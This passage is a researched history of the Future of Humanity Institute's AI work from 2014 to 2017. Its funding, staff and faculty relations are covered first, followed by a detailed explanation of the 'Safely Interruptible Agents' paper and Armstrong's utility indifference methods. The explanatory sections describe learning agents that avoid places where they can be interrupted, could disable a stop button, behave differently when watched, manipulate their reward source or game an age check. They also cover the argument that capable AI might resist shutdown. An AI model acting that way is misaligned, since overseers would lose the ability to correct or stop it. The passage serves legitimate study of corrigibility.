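In December 2015, as FHI was advertising the SAIRC posts, the Leverhulme Trust announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. This separate centre had about ten times SAIRC's money, and its funding lasted ten years instead of three. Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER with Cambridge colleagues. Two Cambridge professors, the philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, would lead it, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

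The new centre had a broader scope than either SAIRC or CSER's work on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the long-term safety of AI at its core, but he also wanted it to study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. He expected the partner universities to have about ten postdoctoral posts between them and most research to start in April 2017. According to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre launched in October 2016.

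FHI won part of the Leverhulme Centre's grant, and they also had people in common. Bostrom directed SAIRC and led the Leverhulme Centre's Oxford branch. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to lead SAIRC and had planned the Leverhulme Centre. Brundage worked for SAIRC and also had a page on the Leverhulme Centre's website.

In its report to FLI, FHI wrote that the Leverhulme Centre would "greatly leverage the work of SAIRC over the coming decade". This claim has some merit. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important effects of a ten-year centre would be to let good researchers expect lasting careers in the field, which SAIRC's one-year payments could not do. But SAIRC deserves little credit for the Leverhulme money, because it had not hired anyone or reported any research when the money was awarded, three months into its own grant.

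### What the centre turned into

In its article from about 2018, FLI described FHI's Governance of AI Program as the main research programme to have "evolved from this center". The overlap in people supports this description. Bostrom and Dafoe directed the programme, and the 2016 list had included both Dafoe's paper with Bostrom and Dafoe's research group with Flynn. However, some of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy.

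The SAIRC grant ran out at about the time of the article. The applicants had promised in their 2015 proposal to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme, told FLI that the programme did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term, because there was still too much uncertainty about the problem.

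## Whom did FHI hire, and how did the growing institute work inside Oxford?

FHI grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, which implies it had about 18 a year earlier. Both figures include support staff and research associates. The associates had jobs elsewhere, so fewer people were on the payroll. Much of the growth had little to do with AI. In its annual review, FHI named seven people it had hired that year, and only Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn worked mainly on AI. The others were a biosecurity specialist, an administrator, and two philosophers, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, who were to set up a separate institute for effective altruism. Three people left in the same year, and Leike moved to DeepMind.

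These were the main people who worked on AI at FHI between 2014 and 2017, apart from Bostrom and the researchers who divided their time between AI and other subjects.

| Person | Role | Time at FHI | Field | Next or later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | Research fellow | From September 2011 | AI safety | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up |
| Daniel Dewey | Research fellow | 2012 to about 2015 | AI safety | Open Philanthropy |
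| Eric Drexler | Senior researcher | Until 2024 | AI safety, nanotechnology | Stayed until FHI closed |
| Owain Evans | Research fellow | From 2015 | AI safety, human preferences | Still at FHI after 2017 |
| Jan Leike | Machine learning research fellow | About six months in 2016 | Reinforcement learning | DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research fellow | From 2016 | AI policy | OpenAI |
| Carrick Flynn | Volunteer, administrator, then research project manager | Project manager from 2016 | AI strategy | FHI's Governance of AI Program |
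| David Abel | Intern | 2016 | Human oversight of learning agents | Later at DeepMind |
| Daniel Filan | Intern | 2016 | Models of human decisions | Doctorate at Berkeley |
| William Saunders | Intern | 2017 | Preventing accidents in training | Later at OpenAI |
| Girish Sastry | Intern | 2017 | Preventing accidents in training | Later at OpenAI |
| Clare Lyle | Intern | 2017 | AI strategy | Later at DeepMind |

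By mid-2017, FHI had three salaried researchers in technical AI safety: Armstrong, Drexler and Evans. Armstrong and Dewey had already been doing such work in 2012, so two years of new grants had added interns and many more collaborators, but hardly any permanent capacity for technical research.

FHI was also short of space in Littlegate House, a plain office building in the centre of Oxford, where staff covered the walls of the main room with whiteboards. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), it had secured 50 per cent more office space, to share with the proposed institute for effective altruism. In the same quarter it gained a temporary administrator and a web officer, while another administrator and the policy researcher Sebastian Farquhar were leaving. It was also planning to reorganise its research management, because arrangements that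 had suited a dozen people no longer worked well. The largest growth came later, and Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic.

### Research associates

FHI's research associates were affiliated with the institute but worked for someone else or independently. Paul Christiano, for example, was an associate while he studied at Berkeley and interned at OpenAI. Katja Grace, who led a survey of AI researchers, was also an associate, as was Allan Dafoe until FHI recruited him from Yale in 2017.

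The arrangement connected FHI to good researchers it could not have hired or kept. It also makes FHI's output look larger than its staff could have produced. FHI's summer 2016 update listed Christiano's blog posts and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he wrote mostly with researchers at Google and OpenAI. Its review of the year listed Leike's prize for the best student paper at a conference that summer. Leike wrote that paper with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor at the Australian National University, among others, and had presumably done most of the work before he reached Oxford.

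### The Tamas fellowships

Salaried technical work depended heavily on one private donor, Alexander Tamas. In January 2012, FHI advertised the first Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship, a three-year post on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". ISPR's *Job* (2012), a copy of the advertisement on an academic society's website, lists a salary between £29,099 and £39,107. The fellow would study the impacts and risks of machine intelligence, current technical developments and foundational questions, but would not build AI applications. The post was open to computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers.

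Dewey joined that year, and in 2014 Tamas was paying for his post. Nobody has published the cost of the fellowship, but an unnamed private donor gave the host programme £225,000 for 2012 to 2014, which is about what one three-year post would cost. That donor may well have been Tamas.

By 2016 the fellowship had become the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, and both Armstrong and Evans held fellowships from it. Evans had also been an FHI-Amlin fellow, so he may have moved from the insurer's funding to Tamas's as the Amlin project ended. Tamas, whose support began two years before *Superintelligence* and three years before Musk's gift, thus funded much of FHI's technical research.

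In 2012 FHI would have taken a philosopher, but when it advertised SAIRC's technical post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, it wanted someone who knew current machine learning research. Such people had many other offers.

### Leike's six months

FHI hired Leike for that post. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Germany and then earned a doctorate in Australia on the theory of reinforcement learning. He stayed at FHI for about six months.

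Jan Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he had chosen FHI because he wanted to go on doing theory. He later came to think that experiments were more valuable for AI safety, because few people had tried them and progress looked easier, and that DeepMind was the better place to do them. He still wanted other people to work on theory, but found it harder himself.

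Pay may also have mattered, since FHI had to keep to Oxford's salary scales, but Leike did not mention it. DeepMind had better support for experiments. Its research engineers specialised in turning researchers' ideas into working code, which left the researchers more time to decide what to try. At FHI, interns did some of the coding. DeepMind's technical safety team was still so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed Leike.

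He became an FHI research associate and was working with Armstrong on a paper in 2017. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's offices in January 2018. This was a fairly good result for a small institute, because it now had a friend inside the laboratory whose research it most wanted to influence. But it had also lost its only specialist in reinforcement learning theory, half a year after hiring him.

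The move also makes it harder to say how much credit FHI deserves for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ough writes that Leike and Christiano helped to create the method after a period at FHI. In it, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the predictions as its reward. Leike and his colleagues used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and AI companies later used it to train chatbots. Leike prototyped it at DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike* page, and the work was a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI. FHI had briefly employed one of the method's inventors and was affiliated with another, so its claim to credit is much weaker than if it had developed the method. Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI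 and then at Anthropic.

### Winning over machine learning researchers

Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI responded partly by going to their conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. Reviewers choose the papers, and having one in the main programme of a leading conference helps a researcher's career considerably.

Early on, FHI wrote with people the field already respected. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of research that might help people get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Stuart Russell had co-written a standard AI textbook, so readers who had never heard of FHI had a reason to look at the article.

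In 2016, FHI's researchers attended at least four of the main AI and machine learning conferences. The annual review lists three papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence: Armstrong and Orseau's "Safely Interruptible Agents" and two that Leike wrote with colleagues from Australia, DeepMind, the University of Alberta and MIRI. Evans's group had two papers at the larger Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, both in workshops, which are smaller meetings alongside the main programme. Workshop papers often present unfinished work and carry less weight.

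This was a respectable year for so small a group, though not enough to settle whether AI safety was real science. Sandberg thinks that publishing at conferences helped make the field credible. That is plausible, but DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, which machine learning researchers already took seriously, were starting to publish on safety at the same time. These labs' involvement probably did more to change opinion than FHI's papers did.

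FHI also used internships to reach machine learning researchers. Evans ran a programme for people who had some training in machine learning and wanted to try working on safety. Abel worked with him on ways for a person to supervise a learning agent, and Filan helped write an online textbook on modelling how people make decisions. In 2017, Saunders, Sastry and Neal Jean joined a project on preventing catastrophes while an agent is still learning. Lyle worked with Brundage on AI strategy instead, including a report on AI and security.

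The Future of Humanity Institute advertised an AI safety post that offered mentoring to strong candidates from nearby fields who were new to the subject. The successful applicant would publish at major conferences and keep up relationships with important laboratories. However, Open Philanthropy had found in 2017 that junior researchers at FHI got little attention from senior scientists. Even so, several of the interns in the table later worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. People with their skills might well have gone there anyway, but FHI had given them early experience of safety research.

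### The Berkeley colloquium

The most ambitious attempt to bring the two groups together was the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which FHI and MIRI held at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, California, from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* says the series was meant to help people with different approaches talk to each other and find joint research projects.

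More than 50 people from 25 institutions came at some point in the 22 days, but on an average day only about 15 were there. They heard 17 talks and held four weekend workshops. These figures are from MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). The workshops dealt with the following problems:

- making an AI system's reasoning visible to people;
- keeping a system reliable when conditions change or it makes mistakes;
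- specifying what people want it to do;
- modelling agents, including situations where several of them interact.

Russell argued in the opening talk that the field should aim for provably beneficial AI systems. Francesca Rossi, president of the organisation behind one of the largest international AI conferences, spoke about building moral preferences into machines. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also spoke. Armstrong and Leike spoke for FHI, according to Timelines Wiki.

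These were senior mainstream AI researchers who would have been unlikely guests at such an event a few years earlier. But the organisers had set out to gather "safety-conscious AI scientists", and some guests, including Dietterich, already had FLI money for safety research, so the guest list is not good evidence that FHI and MIRI had persuaded sceptics.

The workshop on specifying what people want was the most active. Leike and Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's students, led work on the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an idea from Russell's group. In this model, a person and a robot both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot must infer it from the person's behaviour. Participants also discussed agents that manipulate the source of their reward, for example by influencing the person who gives it.

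Some of the work was more practical. With help from Armstrong and Evans, Rafael Cosman and others built small test environments that illustrated safety problems such as interrupting an agent. The environments were made for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of standard tasks that machine learning researchers already used to train and compare reinforcement learning agents. They were probably a better way to interest sceptics than another philosophical argument, because sceptics could test their own agents in them.

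In its summary, MIRI reported some new collaborations and many first conversations but named no finished papers. Participants liked the event but thought it needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make later ones shorter and more focused. The low daily attendance also suggests that three weeks was too long, since few researchers can spend that much time at a meeting.

### Relations with the philosophy faculty

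Conference papers and test environments for software agents did little for FHI's standing in its own faculty. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was often-cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom also tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time he put less pressure on them to publish in the usual places. This freedom was part of FHI's appeal, but it gave philosophers elsewhere in the faculty less reason to value its work.

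The two sides also disagreed about hiring. Bostrom wanted to recruit quickly as his research agenda changed. He thought the faculty's habits came from replacing one specialist in ancient philosophy with another every forty years. A former colleague told Ough that the faculty once moved so slowly that FHI lost a new recruit. Bostrom also complained about the university's pay rules, citing a Yale Law School graduate who began by doing office chores unpaid and then took a junior administrative post that paid "next to nothing". The graduate was almost certainly Carrick Flynn, since Bostrom tells a similar story about "Carrick" in a statement that Sandberg quotes.

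Hiring from other disciplines was a more serious problem. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose subject belonged to another faculty. The university also expected candidates to have conventional academic careers, which in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Junior posts were easier to arrange, and FHI hired Leike and Brundage. But its young machine learning researchers needed guidance from a senior scientist in their own field, the kind of person FHI found hardest to appoint. The weakness that Open Philanthropy noticed was therefore not entirely Bostrom's fault.

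FHI chose to keep some of its contracts short. It usually offered two or three years, partly because Oxford made it very hard to dismiss anyone. According to Sandberg, this let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates, and perhaps 30 per cent of them were offered a chance to stay when their first contract ended. The policy made senior recruitment even harder, because an established scientist with a permanent job and a family would have to give up a lot for a two-year contract.

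The faculty had its own complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook accounts and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Each incident was trivial, but together they made extra work for administrators who gained nothing from FHI's success. Ough does not date these incidents, so some may belong to later years.

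Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in the first part of this period, thought FHI had caused much of the trouble itself. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the proper procedure or told the right person in advance. He admired Bostrom's intellectual independence but did not think it required fighting over paperwork.

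His account deserves considerable weight because he had dealt with the faculty himself and his approach had worked. Sandberg, who is more critical of the university, also concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious communication mistakes. The faculty's version is harder to judge because the university gave Ough only a general statement, and the philosopher who became the faculty's chair in 2018 declined to comment.

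FHI kept growing between 2014 and 2017, though these disputes slowed it down. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened from 2018. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed the institute in April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic group in the same faculty, was still running at the time.

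## What did "Safely Interruptible Agents", the paper with DeepMind, prove?

In 2016, researchers at FHI and Google DeepMind met weekly and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar described in FHI's annual review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind outlined his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. According to FHI, the seminars were still running in early 2017.

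By the middle of that year, Stuart Armstrong had several projects with DeepMind researchers, and the philosopher Toby Ord was also working with the company on AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute mentioned Ord's collaboration in a quarterly update but gave no details.

The best-known result of this work was "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau and Armstrong presented in New York in June 2016. Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* quotes Orseau calling the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". That was a slight exaggeration, since FHI and MIRI had both worked on such problems for years. Armstrong was also a research associate of MIRI, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). The idea behind the paper goes back to his 2010 report on utility indifference.

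### The robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong begin *Safely Interruptible Agents* with the example of a robot in a warehouse. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Its designers gave carrying the larger reward because it is more important.

It rains half the time. When it does, someone has to hurry out, shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets no reward for that trip. Going outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, even ignoring travel time, while sorting brings 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

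Orseau and Armstrong assume throughout that the reward function is correct for the job the designers had in mind. The robot has also drawn the right conclusion from its experience, but that experience includes people's interventions, which the designers regard as external to the task. This differs from the case of the dog that drags the slippers back to the bedroom, where the reward was badly chosen.

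Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way for a robot to avoid interruptions, but a more capable robot might learn to disable its stop button. In its announcement of the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. Whenever the rover goes out of bounds, they switch it off and put it back at the start. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on being reset. Similarly, an automated delivery vehicle should not learn to drive differently when someone is watching.

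Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to fall off a cliff. If the designers delete those episodes, the remaining data contain only the walks along the cliff that went well, and the robot will learn to treat cliffs as safe.

### Compensating the agent

Armstrong's earlier remedy was to compensate the agent for whatever it loses by being interrupted. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. This is a poor precaution against a clever AI, which would start by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed altering the AI's utility function, the measure of how much it values each possible outcome, so that it values its own destruction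 exactly as much as carrying on.

For this to work, the explosion has to depend on a chance event, such as a quantum measurement that almost always sets off the explosives. Given everything that has happened before the event, let U₁ be the average utility that the AI can expect if the explosives go off and U₀ the average if they do not. In worlds where they go off, Armstrong replaces the AI's utility u with

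v = u − U₁ + U₀

and leaves it unchanged in all other worlds. If U₀ is 100 and U₁ is 0, for example, destruction brings a bonus of 100. Both outcomes are now worth 100 on average, so the AI gains nothing by interfering with the odds. The designers can make this change without understanding u. That is its main attraction, because if they understood the AI's goals well enough to correct them, they would hardly need explosives.

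Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied the idea of indifference to an off button. People had sometimes suggested making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to define, and that giving a false belief to a possible superintelligence could be dangerous. Indifference changes only what the AI values. However, an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button, and might take it apart for raw materials.

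The 2015 paper also extended the method to a change of goals. If operators replace an agent's goal u with a new goal v, the agent receives a compensatory reward at the changeover:

(what it would have expected from u) − (what it now expects from v)

An agent that expected 10 from its old goal, u, and expects 3 from its new goal, v, receives 7 to make up the difference. If it expects 50 from v, it loses 40. Either way, it cannot gain by resisting or hastening the change. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues u as if nothing were going to change, then switches fully to v.

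Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a robot working at a concert. It first gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink. Later it serves at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. People check the age of only 1 per cent of the audience, so the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, for an expected reward of 0.99 per person, against about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. A compensatory reward between the two jobs cancels whatever it would gain at the bar. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves anyone with a wristband later.

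Orseau and Armstrong describe compensation as a first attempt that removed the bias from a single interruption. But a robot in training may face thousands of interruptions, and its estimates of the reward each action will bring keep changing meanwhile.

### An interruption as a change of policy

In the warehouse, the robot treats a shutdown as an event in its environment, like a blocked door. Orseau and Armstrong's main idea is to change the robot's behaviour while leaving its environment and observations alone. When the operator presses the button, a different policy temporarily chooses the robot's actions. The robot's record of its experience then looks as if the robot itself had decided to go indoors.

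This helps because many learning algorithms can learn well from a record that contains poor choices. A robot that once went home early can still work out how much it would have earned by staying. But it can't set aside a fact about the world in the same way, such as that half its trips outside end in a shutdown.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, takes the history so far and gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might give 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or has received a signal from a remote control.
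- The bound, θ, also lies between 0 and 1, and limits how often an interruption takes effect. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, chooses the actions during an interruption. It might make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* after history *h* becomes

θ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a, h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a, h)

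Suppose the operator has pressed the button, so I is 1, and θ is 0.9. The interruption policy always goes indoors, while the robot's own policy would do so only 10 per cent of the time. The robot then goes indoors with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

The bound θ is the chance that a press of the button works. It is part of the agent's design and has nothing to do with how often people press the button. With θ at 0.9, one press in ten does nothing.

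The later *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can apply this formula to any policy. So it is easy to make an agent interruptible, but hard to prevent the interruptions from changing what it learns.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

"Safely Interruptible Agents" lets the button fail sometimes because a reinforcement learning agent has to explore. If an interruption always took effect in a certain place, the agent would never find out what its other actions lead to there, and might never learn the best policy. So θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1. But the operators want the button to work, so θ must also rise towards 1 as training goes on.

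The speed matters. Orseau and Armstrong prove that two schedules are slow enough for an agent that usually chooses the action it currently thinks best but explores at random with probability ε. In one of them, ε is 1/√n on the agent's *n*th visit to a given state, and θ, the probability that the button works, is 1 − 1/√n. The button then works 90 per cent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth.

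Suppose the agent has two actions and the operators press the button on every visit. To try the action that neither policy favours on the nth visit, the agent has to escape the interruption (probability 1/√n), explore (again 1/√n) and pick that action at random (½), which gives a combined probability of 1/(2n). Over many visits these probabilities add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅙ + …, which grows without limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often. If θ rose faster, say as 1 − 1/n, the sum would level off and the agent would eventually stop trying the action, perhaps with a wrong estimate of its value.

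### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the behavior that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

To state this exactly, take the history that the agent has produced by time *t*, interruptions included. Let V*ₜ be the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the best possible policy would earn from that point on without further interruptions. Let Vₜ be what the agent's own policy would earn from the same point, also without further interruptions. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of values of θ rising to 1 for which

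V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, in every environment of the kind under study. Orseau and Armstrong call this the strong form. In the weak form the gap has to vanish only on average over time, so the agent may go on making occasional mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

Both values start from the same history because some mistakes are permanent. An agent that has fallen down a hole cannot earn as much reward as one that never fell in, however well it has learned since. The definition therefore requires only that the agent now does the best it can from wherever it is.

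An agent that already has the best policy for its environment is safely interruptible, because no interruption changes that policy. Designers could therefore train a robot first and add the interrupt button afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong were interested in the harder case of an agent that people interrupt while it is still learning.

### A world with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that an agent that takes future interruptions into account when maximizing its reward is not safely interruptible.

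The agent starts in state 1, where it has two actions. Action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. Action *a* earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, *a* again earns 1 and *b* earns nothing, but here an interruption can force the agent to take *b*. The discount factor is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

| What the agent does | Interruptions | Calculation | Value |
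|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses *a* | None | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … | 2 |
| Always chooses *a* | In state 2, with θ at least 0.5 | At most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5, before later interruptions | Less than 1.75 |
| Always chooses *b* in state 1 | None, because it never reaches state 2 | 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … | 1.8 |

In the middle row, the agent earns 1 at the first step. At the second step, an interruption leaves it with nothing at least half the time, so its expected reward is at most 0.5, which the discount reduces to 0.25. Without further interruptions, the remaining steps would add only 0.5, for a total of at most 1.75. Later interruptions bring the total below that.

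An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore choose *b* and stay in state 1, since 1.8 is more than 1.75. It avoids the only place where anyone can interrupt it, just as the robot avoided the yard. Without interruptions the best policy is worth 2, so the agent falls short by 0.2 at every step forever and fails even the weak form of the definition.

A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing *a*, so it keeps entering the state where people can interrupt it and gets less reward than it could by staying away. It does this only if its learning method leaves the interruptions out of its estimates.

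### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the agent receives a reward *r* and reaches a new state *s′*. It then moves its estimate towards *r* plus γ times the value of being in *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. The learning rate, α, determines how far the estimate moves.

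The two algorithms differ only in how they value the new state. Q-learning uses the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next. Researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy", because Q-learning can learn the value of one policy while the agent follows another.

| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) | Next action in the formula |
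|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] | The one with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | The one the agent actually takes |
| Safe-Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] | One drawn from the agent's own policy |

The two-state world shows why this matters. Suppose the agent has already learned the values that are correct for state 2 without interruptions, 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. It now takes *a* in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take *b*.

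Q-learning ignores the forced action. The best action in state 2 is still worth 2, so the new estimate for *a* in state 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without an interruption. Sarsa uses the forced action, which is worth 1, and gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's results average 1.75. This is already below the 1.8 the agent can get by always choosing *b*, and it falls further as the agent lowers its estimates for state 2, so the agent will learn to stay in state 1.

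Orseau and Armstrong prove in general that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong form, provided that the agent keeps exploring enough. They also prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak form, because its value estimates converge to those of the interrupted policy.

Safe-Sarsa fixes this by changing the update. When an interruption forces an action on the agent, the update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. In the example, Safe-Sarsa would nearly always draw *a* and so arrive at 2, as Q-learning does. Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong form.

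The repair amounts to the compensation that Armstrong had proposed earlier. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate what an agent should receive when its reward stays the same but its policy changes. For Sarsa, the compensation is

α γ [Q(s′, the action it would have taken) − Q(s′, the action it took)]

In the example, the compensation is α × 0.5 × (2 − 1), or half of α, which makes up the difference between 1.5 and 2. For Q-learning the compensation is zero, because its estimates do not depend on the policy the agent follows. A later post, *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives this as the reason off-policy agents such as Q-learners are already safely interruptible.

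### An ideal agent

Orseau and Armstrong study versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that need a table entry for every action in every state, so the theorems about these algorithms apply only to fairly simple worlds. Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that far more capable systems might resist shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong answered with a counterexample, an agent that can learn to act well in an enormous range of environments and is still safely interruptible.

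Orseau and Armstrong adapted an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had described in 2011. They could not use AIXI, the obvious candidate, because it does not explore enough to be sure of eventually acting well and so cannot meet the definition. AIXI, devised by Hutter, is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and plans accordingly. The 2011 agent is also purely theoretical, and no computer could run it.

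This agent has a numbered list of every computable deterministic environment, meaning every world without chance that a program could simulate. It assumes it is in the first world on the list that fits everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that world. When it sees something that does not fit, it moves down the list. From time to time it explores by acting at random for a stretch of steps, and these stretches slowly get longer.

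Interruptions could prevent this agent from discovering a mistake. Suppose it has the wrong belief about which world it is in, and only a particular series of actions would reveal the error. If people interrupted every attempt at that series, the agent would never correct its belief.

The proof shows that this does not happen if θ rises slowly enough. When a mistaken belief about its world leads the agent to a policy clearly worse than the best one, some series of actions of a fixed length will always expose the error. During any long enough stretch of exploration, the agent has a small chance of avoiding interruption throughout and taking those actions by chance. That probability shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the agent is certain to succeed eventually. The agent can therefore stay mistaken about its world only where the mistake does not make its policy worse in the long run.

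To get this result, Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often. The original agent began to explore at step *t* with probability 1/t, which would have required θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(log t). With natural logarithms, the button would work only about 62 per cent of the time after a million steps. They called this rate "unsatisfyingly slow". They raised the probability of exploring to roughly 1/√t, which allows θ to rise as 1 − 1/log t and reach about 93 per cent by the same point. They also stopped the agent from changing its policy between stretches of exploration, which simplified the proof.

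The agent is safely interruptible only in the weak form. It never stops exploring, and it acts at random while it explores, so its behaviour converges to the best behaviour only on average.

This is a valid but narrow answer to Bostrom and Omohundro. It shows that great ability to learn and plan does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. But the agent in the theorem is designed to calculate what each plan would earn if it carried out the plan without interruption. A different capable agent might well take future interruptions into account, as the reward-maximising agent in the two-state world does.

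### What each result assumes

Orseau and Armstrong ran no experiments, so the results are only as general as the assumptions behind the proofs.

| Result | Environment | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The best uninterrupted policy is safely interruptible (strong form) | One given environment | The agent already has the policy |
| The policy that earns most under interruption is not safely interruptible in general | The two-state world | Discount factor of 0.5; θ at least 0.5 |
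| Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible (strong form) | Finitely many states, each reachable from every other; the next state depends only on the present state and action | Bounded rewards; suitable learning rates; enough exploration; θ rises to 1 |
| Sarsa is not safely interruptible | As for Q-learning | As for Q-learning |
| The adapted Lattimore–Hutter agent is safely interruptible (weak form) | Any computable deterministic environment | Unlimited computation; rewards between 0 and 1; θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) |

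For Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, "enough exploration" means that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy becomes less and less random. Suitable learning rates shrink over time so that the estimates settle, but slowly enough that they don't settle before they are right. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the decision to interrupt, and the behaviour during an interruption, depend only on the agent's present state, mainly to keep the proofs simple.

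The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is the most awkward one for a safety result. It means that the robot can always return to an earlier state, so it can never do permanent damage, yet preventing such damage is one of the main reasons to have an emergency button.

The theorem about the ideal agent does not need this requirement, but it uses a lenient definition, which compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. A robot that burned down the warehouse early in its training could still count as safely interruptible if it later acted as well as possible given the damage.

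## What did the interruptibility result leave unsolved, and how has it held up?

Several news outlets presented "Safely Interruptible Agents" as a "big red button" for switching off dangerous AI. Orseau and Armstrong had used that phrase in their abstract. Gizmodo said the paper described how to build such a button into AI, and mentioned films in which a robot learns to ignore a command to turn off. In a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute also published, MIRI listed articles in Newsweek, BBC News and elsewhere and called the coverage "often hyperbolic".

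Orseau and Armstrong assumed an off switch, which is easy to build, and asked what a learning agent comes to prefer after people have used the switch many times. Gizmodo's robot films were therefore closer to the subject than the headlines about a kill switch.

### Limits of the theorems

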